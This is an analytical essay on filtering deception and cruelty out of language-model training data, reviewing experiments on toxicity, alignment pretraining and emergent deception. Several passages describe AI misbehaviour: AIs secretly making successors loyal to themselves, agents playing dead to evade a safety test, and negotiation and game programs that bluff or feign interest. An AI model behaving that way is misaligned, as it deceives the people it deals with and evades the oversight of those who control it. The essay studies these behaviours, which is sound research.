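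Stories may be among those examples, but none of the three studies trained models with and without them. The closest thing to evidence is that the models were more likely to choose the old location when a passage ended "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it ended "David goes to get the wine from the", even if David had watched Marta move the wine. People show the same bias to about the same degree. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or wrong, so the word itself becomes a clue. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that this bias appears during pretraining and that they could produce it by adjusting a direction in the model's activations associated with "think".

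A model could learn that association without reading about any lies. "She thinks the shop is open until six, but it closes at five" describes an innocent mistake, and so does the story about the wine, since Marta isn't trying to fool anyone. A corpus stripped of deception would still contain many false beliefs, but far fewer that somebody deliberately creates and maintains, as Iago does.

It is unclear whether a model could manage without those cases. The larger OLMo 2 model usually gave the correct location of the wine at the start and the end, but when asked who had first put it away, it tended to answer Marta instead of David. If a model's understanding is that patchy, it may depend on many similar examples in training, and a filter would remove the more complicated ones. A stronger model with a better grasp of the scene might need fewer examples.

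### The retired nurse's question

Users would notice the practical losses more easily, but the evidence for them is indirect. Rathi and Radford's models did little better than chance on medical exams after medical text was filtered from their training data, which shows that thorough filtering can remove working knowledge. The studies above include no similar test of knowledge about fraud.

A filter for deception might remove several kinds of text that an assistant would draw on to give the retired nurse who bought the flooded car a good answer. Suppose she tells the assistant that she has found silt under the carpet, and admits that she bought the car partly because she wrongly assumed it was still under warranty. The dealer has offered a small refund if she drops her complaint. He now says he needs his manager's approval, which might be easier to get if she accepted less.

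| What the nurse needs to know | Where a model could have learned it | Why a filter might cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Silt suggests a flood, and a newly shampooed carpet may be hiding more | The consumer guide to flooded cars | It explains how sellers hide damage |
| She may have a claim even though her own mistake also influenced her | *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* and later judgments | They describe frauds in detail |
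| Auction and repair records can show what a dealer knew | News reports of similar trials | They repeat the dealers' lies |
| The manager may be an excuse for reducing the offer | *Getting to Yes* | It describes the trick step by step |

Without these texts, the assistant could still tell her what water does to a car and when a buyer can return one, because repair manuals and consumer statutes would remain in the corpus. But its advice would be worst where the dealer was being dishonest, because it might treat the dealer's story about the manager as an ordinary delay and advise her to wait.

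The assistant could also look things up. Ball and Hackemann (2026) note in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that a model can use information missing from its pretraining if somebody supplies it later. A web search would quickly turn up a guide to flooded cars. The manager is more of a problem, because the nurse hasn't asked about him and an assistant that has never read about this trick has less reason to look it up. A capable model might still become suspicious by reasoning about what the dealer stands to gain.

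Most of the damage in this example comes from removing depictions. If the developer cut only the dealer's advertisement and the forum post about shampooing carpets, all four kinds of text in the table would remain, and the nurse would get almost the same answer.

Historians, defense lawyers and security teams would also lose help from the model. A historian reading SS records needs to know that "special treatment" often meant killing, and a model that had read no histories of the Holocaust might take the phrase literally. A lawyer whose client moved stolen money for a gang may need to show that he could have believed it was an ordinary payroll job, which requires accounts of how such gangs recruit people. A company's security team might ask the model whether an urgent email about a supplier's new bank details is a scam. Research cited in *What Are They Filtering Out?* found that removing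 toxic text from training data made models worse at recognizing it, and the same might be true of scams.

This argument rests on examples and could overstate the loss. Facts about fraud turn up in many places, and a filter would miss some of them. The historian could consult a specialist glossary. But a filter that leaves enough text for a model to help the nurse would probably also leave enough for the model to learn how the dealer cheated her.

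### Who disappears from the corpus

Some filters also change which people appear in a model's training text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier tested seven filters on samples of web pages from August 2024. They matched the names in the pages to a database of 10.8 million people, and sorted the people by gender and by whether they were Western or what the researchers call postcolonial, a group that includes members of minorities such as African Americans. They then counted how many mentions each filter removed from the samples, which contained about 128,000 mentions on average.

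| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
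| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the first five filters, which look for harmful language, removed a larger share of the mentions of one group of women, usually Western women, than of any other group. The last two, which keep pages that resemble supposedly good writing, removed mentions of men at higher rates. These quality filters removed far more text overall, yet the one based on Wikipedia kept about nine-tenths of the sentences that the harm filters flagged.

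The differences between groups look smaller when we calculate what remains. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, and would account for 21.2% after the Shutterstock list and 24.7% after the OpenWebText filter. Some of the loss was also intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, and a developer may well want to leave pornography out.

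The words that triggered the filters are more worrying for a developer who wants to remove cruelty. The most frequent Hatebase matches involved "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". A rule that removes every sentence containing "slave" will remove both slaveholders' boasts and the testimony of people who escaped slavery. The Shutterstock matches included "sex", which appears in health advice and debates about same-sex marriage, and "dick", which is also a man's name.

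The makers of C4, the web corpus discussed earlier, cleaned it with the Shutterstock list. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, a 2021 audit by Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that this filtering was associated with fewer words for groups vulnerable to discrimination. The newer test would miss much of this problem because it counted only named individuals with entries in a database, so it would leave out a page about lesbians in general or about an enslaved woman whose name nobody recorded.

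A better classifier would avoid many of these mistakes, since it could tell a slur from a historical account. It would not help if the developer also wanted to remove the historical account. Some people appear in the written record mainly because others hurt them. Thucydides names none of the Melians who died, and if a filter removed his account of the massacre for its cruelty, a model might never read about them. The same is true of many women who have written about abusive husbands. Vetter and colleagues found first-person accounts of abuse among the documents that most strongly activated harmful features, so a filter that used those features would probably remove such accounts.

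### Filters and censorship

Governments and companies sometimes want to suppress accounts of cruelty for reasons unrelated to safety. Ball and Hackemann argue that methods for making models safe, including filtering training text, work equally well for censorship. The same technique can remove bomb-making instructions or accounts of a historical event, depending on who chooses what to remove.

Filtering is the least convenient method for a censor, who needs control of the whole training process and enough computing power to train a model from scratch. But it has deeper effects than methods that act later, such as further training or hidden instructions to an assistant. A user may get around an instruction not to discuss a massacre, but can't extract an account of it from a model whose training text never mentioned it.

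Their main evidence comes from China. According to a 2024 Financial Times report they cite, Chinese companies filter out "problematic" information at the start and collect keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Western models give somewhat censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, apparently because government censors have already screened so much of the available text in that script.

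That last finding also supports the best reply to Ball and Hackemann, which is that every corpus is already selected. A developer who refuses to filter still depends on what governments allowed, what publishers printed and what people chose to put online. OpenWebText, for example, consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. If selection is unavoidable, it seems better for developers to do it deliberately and explain their reasons.

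Studies of political text suggest that this existing selection matters. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the pretraining corpora it covers. Across policy issues, the average correlation between the positions in the training text and those the models expressed was 0.88. The correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the models' views, but these findings make it hard to call an unfiltered corpus neutral. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which examines models' views on US Supreme Court cases, compares the few engineers who decide which sources are trustworthy to the religious authorities who once decided which books belonged in scripture.

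The reply refutes the view that leaving a corpus alone avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that all selection is equally dangerous. Upvotes on Reddit favor some subjects over others, but they don't systematically remove every account of a particular crime. A government that wants to hide a massacre needs a tool that recognizes descriptions of officials killing civilians, even when the wording is polite or indirect. A good filter for depictions of cruelty would do that, while a filter for scam emails would be of little use.

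A government with this much control over a company can probably already order it to build such a tool, so safety researchers would add little to a determined censor's abilities. But they might provide an excuse. Ball and Hackemann warn that governments could stretch the category of "harmful content" to cover whatever they dislike. If companies already routinely removed accounts of cruelty, the omission of one massacre would attract less attention.

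Outsiders would have trouble noticing what had been removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight general approaches to keeping harmful text out, from lists of banned websites to a company's own safety policy. The more recent reports tended to give less detail, and many developers didn't release the code or data needed to repeat the filtering. Ball and Hackemann want companies to disclose such information at least to independent auditors. An auditor with a list of the removed documents could check whether reports on the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 had been removed along with scam emails.

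## Training with and without the text and comparing behavior

A developer who could accept these losses would still want evidence that filtering makes models behave better. The most direct test is to pretrain otherwise identical models on different corpora and compare their behavior. The main experiments of this kind varied the amount of rude text, text about AI, or text about dangerous biology. They left ordinary depictions of human deception and cruelty in place, so we can only infer by analogy what removing those depictions would do.

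### Removing rude text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For some of these models, they scored every document in the web corpus C4 with Perspective, the toxicity tool described earlier, and removed those above a chosen score. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on the tasks they wanted to test, so that no model would do badly just because a task was unfamiliar.

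Models trained on more strictly filtered text generated less toxic text. But they were also worse at recognizing toxic text and, on average, at answering questions unrelated to toxicity.

| Documents removed from C4 | Share of C4 kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
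| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |

A cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of C4, but Gehman and colleagues found that only 2.1% of OpenWebText pages scored 0.5 or higher. The two corpora probably don't differ enough to explain that gap, so the teams may have applied the scoring tool differently.

The question-answering scores may have fallen only because the filtered models had less text to learn from. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by removing the same amount of text at random. However, a separate filter for writing quality discarded more than half of C4 and still raised the average score by 0.7%, so training on less text doesn't always lower scores. Dropping the least toxic 8% raised the average score by 1.7%, and the resulting models were the best at recognizing toxicity.

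The quality filter also made models generate more toxic text, which is plausible because high-quality text can contain toxic language. In the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources, books scored high for quality but also had the most profanity, insults and sexual content. When Longpre and colleagues left out the books, which made up 7% of the Pile, toxic output fell by about 6%, but performance also fell by 1.3% on recognizing toxicity and 2.7% on answering questions. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of C4 and caused the same 2.7% loss on answering questions, although figures from different corpora are only roughly comparable.

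Perspective scores text for insults, threats and obscenity, so these results provide little evidence about polite deceit. The models also had no post-training, which a developer can use to make a model's output less rude.

### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether training on toxic text might make a model easier to correct. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and varied the posts' share of the total from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points.

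As the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 20%, the models' output became more toxic without any intervention. The researchers then found the direction in each model's activations associated with toxicity and steered the model away from it as it generated text. With this steering, the models trained partly on 4chan were less toxic than the model trained only on C4. Their toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, but stayed below that of the C4 model.

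Li and colleagues explain this with an idea they call entanglement. A model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions to put them in, so some of the directions overlap. Suppose the direction for insults lies at an angle of 20 degrees to the direction for football. Pushing the model one unit away from insults would then also push it 0.94 units away from football, because the cosine of 20 degrees is 0.94. If the two directions were at right angles, the model could keep talking about football normally. For a concept *i*, with *v* standing for a direction of length one, the measure is

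entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

A value of 0 means the concept overlaps with nothing, and a value of 1 means it shares its line with another concept.

To see how training text affects this, the researchers built a tiny network with four dimensions for twelve concepts. Average entanglement in such a network could not fall below 0.43, and most concepts ended up around 0.8. A concept that rarely appeared in training was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is similarly rare in a filtered corpus, a model may represent it in a direction it also uses for something else.

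In the larger models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, one of the small components of a layer. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on the most 4chan text, and more of them were highly accurate. This shows that the model represented toxicity more clearly, but not necessarily that the concept overlapped less with others, because the researchers did not measure entanglement in these models.

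Stronger steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to account for that. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and prediction error on ordinary web pages. Lower is better in every column.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
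| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the C4 model with medium steering, and it also predicted ordinary text better. At higher strengths, the advantage was less consistent. When both models had a prediction error of nearly 2.9, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The best scores, in the last row, required steering so strong that it roughly halved the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token.

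The benefit also depended on how the models were corrected. When Li and colleagues trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, the version with 10% 4chan scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the C4 version. When they trained on good answers alone, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3, so a developer using that method would gain little from including 4chan.

The 4chan posts were added to the C4 text, and no model got the same amount of harmless forum chatter instead, so some of the benefit may have come from more text or a more conversational style. 4chan also consists mostly of enactments, since its users really are insulting people. Novels and news reports might teach a model what cruelty is without giving it so many insults to copy, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

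### Removing text about AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues changed a different part of the corpus, the text about AI. They suspected that models learn how an AI assistant behaves partly from this text. If so, HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, might influence an assistant more than a human villain such as Iago does.

The researchers worked with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed documents that mentioned AI, using the broad keyword filter described earlier. The filter flagged any document containing certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or certain combinations, such as "robot" and "kills". They wanted it to catch all 230 of their sample documents about misbehaving AIs and other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, while flagging less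 than 10% of the corpus. As a result, it also removed a lot of harmless text, including a news story about a public meeting on military ethics.

Two other models were trained on the whole corpus plus extra documents written by AI models, which made up about 1% of the training text. One set of documents showed AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, and the other showed them behaving badly. The documents included news articles, lectures and film plots.

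The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 multiple-choice questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor share its developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers based the extra documents on the situations in these questions. Claude wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook. No extra documents covered those, so they test whether what the models learned carries over to new situations.

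The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The last two columns give the results after post-training, when the researchers told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining corpus | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Assistant, article questions | Assistant, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
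| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving badly | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving well | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| AI text removed, plus AIs behaving well | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

Filtering clearly changed the base models' answers, reducing the misaligned share on the article questions from 45% to 31%. But some of that difference may come from a tendency to choose whichever answer is listed first, which was strongest in the unfiltered model. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. If the unfiltered model chose the first answer 60% of the time but otherwise had the same preferences as the filtered model, it would score about 35%, so this tendency probably explains only a few of the 14 points.

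It is harder to say which part of the removed text mattered. The filter removed neutral and favorable writing about AI as well as hostile portrayals. On separate personality tests, the filtered base model's answers were closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model's, and it scored worse on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. A developer who removed only the hostile portrayals might get a better result or a worse one.

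Post-training narrowed the gap on the article questions from about 14 points to 6. Some of the benefit of filtering survived, but the test was not very demanding, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned users' harmful requests, while the questions concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. More relevant examples might have narrowed the gap further.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned answer less often than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that bad text can make a model easier to correct. But when the researchers added similar documents only near the end of pretraining, the post-trained models did worse than the unfiltered one, choosing the misaligned answer about 42% of the time on the article questions. The researchers have no clear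 explanation for this. They trained only one model on each corpus because each cost about $35,000, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the odder results.

### Adding good examples

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs worked much better than filtering. The misaligned share fell to 9% on the article questions and 6% on the textbook questions, and it stayed low after post-training. Filtering as well lowered the share after post-training by at most two more points. If a developer can get most of the benefit by adding 1% to a corpus, it is hard to justify removing 9% for the same purpose.

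The added documents often described an AI that considered doing something harmful, decided against it and gave its reasons. A filter that removed every description of an AI planning to deceive someone would have removed many of the documents that worked best.

The results also suggest that a developer can change how an assistant answers these questions without removing human villains from the corpus. The AI filter would have removed a document about a human liar only if it also mentioned AI. The model with the added documents was trained on the whole corpus, including the text about swindlers and murderers, and still improved a great deal. This doesn't show that human villains have no effect, since every model was trained on text that included them.

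Tice and colleagues rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories reduced misaligned answers far less than the more factual documents did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because much of the novels' text is scenery and plot, and their situations are unlike those in the test. Still, the weak effect of good AI characters suggests that bad human characters in novels may also do little to corrupt an assistant. A larger model might learn more from both kinds of character.

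The 9% figure warrants caution because the extra documents closely matched the subject of the test, and choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The benefit was also narrow, since the added documents hardly changed the base models' scores for general personality traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits. Models given the extra documents also averaged two to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

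Ordinary training can produce similar scores. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned answer on 7.7% of the article questions when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Its developers did not use these documents, but they gave it far more training overall. The extra documents may therefore matter most when the rest of the training is weak.

### Knowledge and propensity

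The best results for filtering come from an attempt to remove knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release models that anyone could download and modify, without teaching the models biology that might help someone make a weapon. Tice and colleagues later built their own baseline from this project's unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers and flagged the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of those terms. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document. A milder version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the final stage of pretraining, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

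The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, including high school and college biology questions. On questions about the dangerous material, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with only post-training safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the leading safeguards but did not restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models.

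The filtered models could still answer questions about a relevant paper when the researchers put its abstract in the prompt.

Filtering for toxicity was much less successful. In Safety Pretraining, for example, models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering works well for removing precise knowledge but not for removing tendencies to behave in a certain way. A model that has never read the few papers on a laboratory method is unlikely to work the method out for itself. But it doesn't need any specialized facts to insult someone or agree to a harmful request.

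The conjecture fits the separability curve described earlier. Papers that teach laboratory methods are a small part of the corpus and use unusual words, so a filter can remove most of them and leave nearly everything else. Insults and lies appear throughout the corpus, so even a good filter would leave plenty of examples.

The results in *Alignment Pretraining* are a problem for the strictest version of this view. Choosing to deceive one's developers looks like a propensity, and filtering made such choices less common both before and after post-training. According to the persona selection model, an assistant's behavior depends on predictions about the character it is playing. So even if the base models were only predicting what an AI would do, which is a kind of knowledge about AI, that knowledge may not be clearly separate from an inclination to behave the same way.

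The effect of filtering may depend on how concentrated the relevant text is. Writing about AI, like writing about virology, has its own vocabulary, so a keyword list could catch most of it by flagging 9.3% of pretraining documents. Human deceit has no such vocabulary, so if concentration is what matters, filtering could change an assistant's beliefs about how AIs behave but do little to its general understanding of lying. Filtering might also work against a fraud that requires specialized knowledge, such as exploiting a flaw in a payment system.

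The conjecture fits better with the evidence on how long the effects last. Tice and colleagues trained their assistants on another 728 million tokens of harmless material, mainly Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the misalignment rates hardly changed. But filtering did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. An attacker has to supply a great many facts to restore the missing biology, but may only need to point an assistant toward a kind of character it already knows to make it malicious, and many evil people remain in a corpus after the evil robots are removed.

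Two 2026 studies of fine-tuning data give different impressions of how well filtering can remove a propensity. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, researchers instructed an AI model to write records of AI agents using software tools and to include harmful actions. They deleted those actions and trained other models on the rest, but these models still became misaligned. The researchers suspect that the instructions left traces throughout the records, perhaps in the wording or the order in which the agents used their tools.

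If human writing carried similar traces, dropping everything by a dishonest author might work better than dropping only the dishonest passages, which would support the author filter that earlier sections criticized. But a swindler's soup recipe probably carries much weaker traces than a record that a model wrote while instructed to misbehave. The author filter would also leave villains written by honest novelists in the corpus.

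*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports more success. The researchers took 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations that had already passed a content check, used a model to predict which ones would cause misalignment, and removed those before fine-tuning. On a multiple-choice test, this filter led to the least misalignment in all four models, though a simpler classifier did equally well on one of them. Removing half the conversations at random was the worst of the four approaches for three of the models, so having less data did not explain the improvement. In simulated conversations, however, concerning behavior decreased only in the longest, which ran for 30 turns.

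Both studies started with pretrained models, which had already learned about deception before training on any of this data. The studies show how hard or easy it can be to keep a new tendency out, but not whether a different corpus would have prevented the models from learning the concept.

### Models that stop reading in 1930

A simpler way to remove nearly all writing about modern AI is to train models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court judgments. Its "modern twin" has the same design but was trained on recent web pages. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model about half that size and compares it with others whose training text ends in 1875, 1899 or 1900.

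Unlike a corpus stripped of human villains, the training text of a model with a 1930 cutoff can include *Othello*, the judgment in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* and accounts of Victorian murders. But it contains almost nothing about computers, let alone chatbots that deceive their developers. If such a model proved much more trustworthy than a similar model trained on modern text, that would suggest that writing about AI does more harm than writing about wicked people.

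Limiting training text to an early period doesn't remove cruelty. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced a stock antisemitic figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger model invented population statistics about foreign Jews in the style of a serious newspaper. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single examples, and the hostile ones came from a prompt that named the subject, so they show that the models could produce this prejudice, but not how often they would do so unprompted. *Wieszcz-XIX* deliberately doesn't suppress it, because historians need the models to reflect their period accurately.

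Talkie is not yet a clean test of whether older text makes a safer assistant. Levine and colleagues compared it with its twin on language, arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, but not on honesty or willingness to harm people. Some later text also got past the date filter, so the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Many of its old books came from error-prone scans, which could make it worse than its twin for reasons unrelated to the books' subject matter.

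Its post-training introduced a larger problem. The researchers began with old etiquette books, letter-writing manuals and cookbooks, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's answers and trained the model on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. If the finished assistant were honest, much of that honesty might have come from Claude. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in the numbered lists common on modern websites.

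A better test would compare the two base models before any of this post-training. The questions would have to change too, because the older model's training text, which ends in 1930, has nothing about an AI copying itself to another server. Researchers could instead ask both models what a trusted clerk would do if he found a way to alter his employer's accounts without getting caught.

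## Whether deception can arise with no examples of it

Even if a developer could produce a corpus in which nobody lies, hides anything or mentions anyone who did, an assistant trained on it might come to deceive people. Every skill that deception requires also has honest uses, so the corpus would still teach those skills.

### A seller with a bad gearbox

To deceive someone on purpose, a speaker has to know what is true, know what the listener believes, foresee how words will change that belief, and have a goal that a false belief would serve. A repair manual explains what is true about gearboxes. The story in which Marta moves the wine while David is out shows that people can have false beliefs, though she isn't trying to fool him. Any good textbook shows how to choose words for their effect on a reader. The goal can come later, when a developer rewards the model for results or a user gives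 it a task.

Suppose a man is selling a car with a failing gearbox, and he knows about the fault but the buyer doesn't. The buyer would pay $8,000 for a sound car and $5,000 for one with this fault. The buyer knows that a fifth of such cars have it, so if he learns nothing about this one, he will pay 0.8 × $8,000 + 0.2 × $5,000 = $7,400.

| What the seller says | What the buyer believes | Price |
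|---|---|---|
| "The gearbox is failing." | The car is faulty | $5,000 |
| Nothing about the gearbox | There is a 20% chance of a fault | $7,400 |
| "The gearbox is fine." | The car is sound | $8,000 |

A seller who cares only about the price will prefer lying to staying silent, and staying silent to telling the truth. The risk of getting caught can change this. If getting caught would cost him $10,000, he makes more by lying than by telling the truth only if the chance of getting caught is below 30%.

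The seller can work all this out without ever having heard a lie. The sentence he needs, "The gearbox is fine," already appears in plenty of honest advertisements. Even if he never thinks about the buyer's mind, he will drift toward the same sentence by trying out different remarks and repeating whichever ones bring in the most money.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a similar bargain in which the buyer deceives the seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange while the seller watches. The seller infers which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second round. A simple buyer takes the fruit that is worth more to it after accounting for the walk. A more sophisticated buyer works out what the seller will infer from each choice, and may accept a worse fruit to get a better price later. The researchers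 rewarded buyers only for fruit, minus the price paid and a penalty for walking, and never for misleading the seller. Sellers that could anticipate the trick relied less on the buyer's first choice.

These agents had no text to copy, but the researchers had built in their ability to model each other. The simulation shows that the component skills are enough for deception, but not that a language model would learn them from honest text and combine them. A base model trained on the clean corpus would probably predict that the car seller admits the fault, because every seller in the corpus did so. Training that rewarded sales would have to overcome that tendency.

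### Bluffing without human games

Some game-playing programs have learned to bluff without seeing a human play. In poker, the reason to bluff is arithmetic. Suppose the pot holds $1 and a player bets another $1. The opponent must risk $1 to win $2, so if a share *b* of such bets are bluffs, calling the bet gains the opponent on average

2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1 dollars

If the player never bluffs, the opponent can fold to every bet, and the player's best hands win only the $1 already in the pot. If a third of the player's bets are bluffs, the opponent can't do better by always calling or always folding. A program that plays enough hands can discover this from its winnings.

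*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that the poker program Pluribus bluffed human players into folding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) notes that self-play from scratch, in which a program learns only from games against itself, had been enough to reach superhuman play in poker.

Stratego is a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and can't see the ranks of the opponent's. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained a program called DeepNash entirely by having it play against itself. It then won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players. In one match, DeepNash chased a high-ranking piece with a low-ranking Scout, as if the Scout were the 10, the strongest piece. The opponent brought up a Spy, the one piece that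 can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another match, DeepNash moved its real 10 so boldly that the opponent took it for a bluff and attacked it with an 8.

DeepNash keeps no explicit record of what its opponent might believe. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. It is unclear whether the moves that led the opponent to lose the Spy meet the working definition of deception used so far, which requires a deliberate attempt to create a false belief.

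Selection, an even simpler process, can have a similar result. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents came to "play dead" during a safety test meant to eliminate the fastest-replicating variants. Agents that appeared inactive survived the test, so selection favored them.

These cases show that behavior that misleads an opponent can arise without human examples. They are weaker evidence about lying to customers, because poker and Stratego players have agreed to a game in which bluffing is allowed, and the programs bluff with bets and pieces instead of words. Self-play also works less well when a program has to talk. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that programs left to invent their own way of communicating have ended up with language people can't understand. To deceive a person in English, a program has to learn English from people, though those people could all be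 honest.

### Feigned interest in books

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They paid people to negotiate in pairs over a few books, hats and balls, and collected 5,808 of these dialogues. Each person had a private list of what the items were worth to them. The researchers trained a small model to imitate the negotiators, then improved it in two ways. First, they rewarded it for the value of the items it won in practice negotiations against a fixed copy of the imitation model. Second, they had it draft ten replies at each turn, simulate how the conversation might continue after each, and send the one with the best expected result.

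In one negotiation, the model and a person had to divide two hats, four books and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the model, and the other items were worth nothing to it. It first asked for the hats and the books, offering the person the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and gave up the books as if this were a concession. It scored 10 out of 10, and the person scored 6. Peters and Guber used the same tactic on Sony when they gave up two issues they had never cared about. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of this tactic and concluded that their models had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

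The people in the dialogues were "generally honest", according to the paper, but some may have feigned interest too, so the model could have had a few examples to copy. It could also have learned to feign interest without any. "You can have the ball if I can have everything else" is an honest offer if the speaker wants the books, but the same words are misleading if they don't. Even if the researchers had deleted every dialogue in which a person feigned interest, the model could still have learned that sentence from the others.

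The fully improved model bargained harder, but only 57% of its negotiations with people ended in agreement, compared with 77% for the plain imitator. When it did reach a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1.

### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. They don't have to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program that played 40 games in an online league and scored more than twice the human average. Unlike DeepNash, Cicero had plenty of human deception to learn from, because Meta had trained its language model on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from human games.

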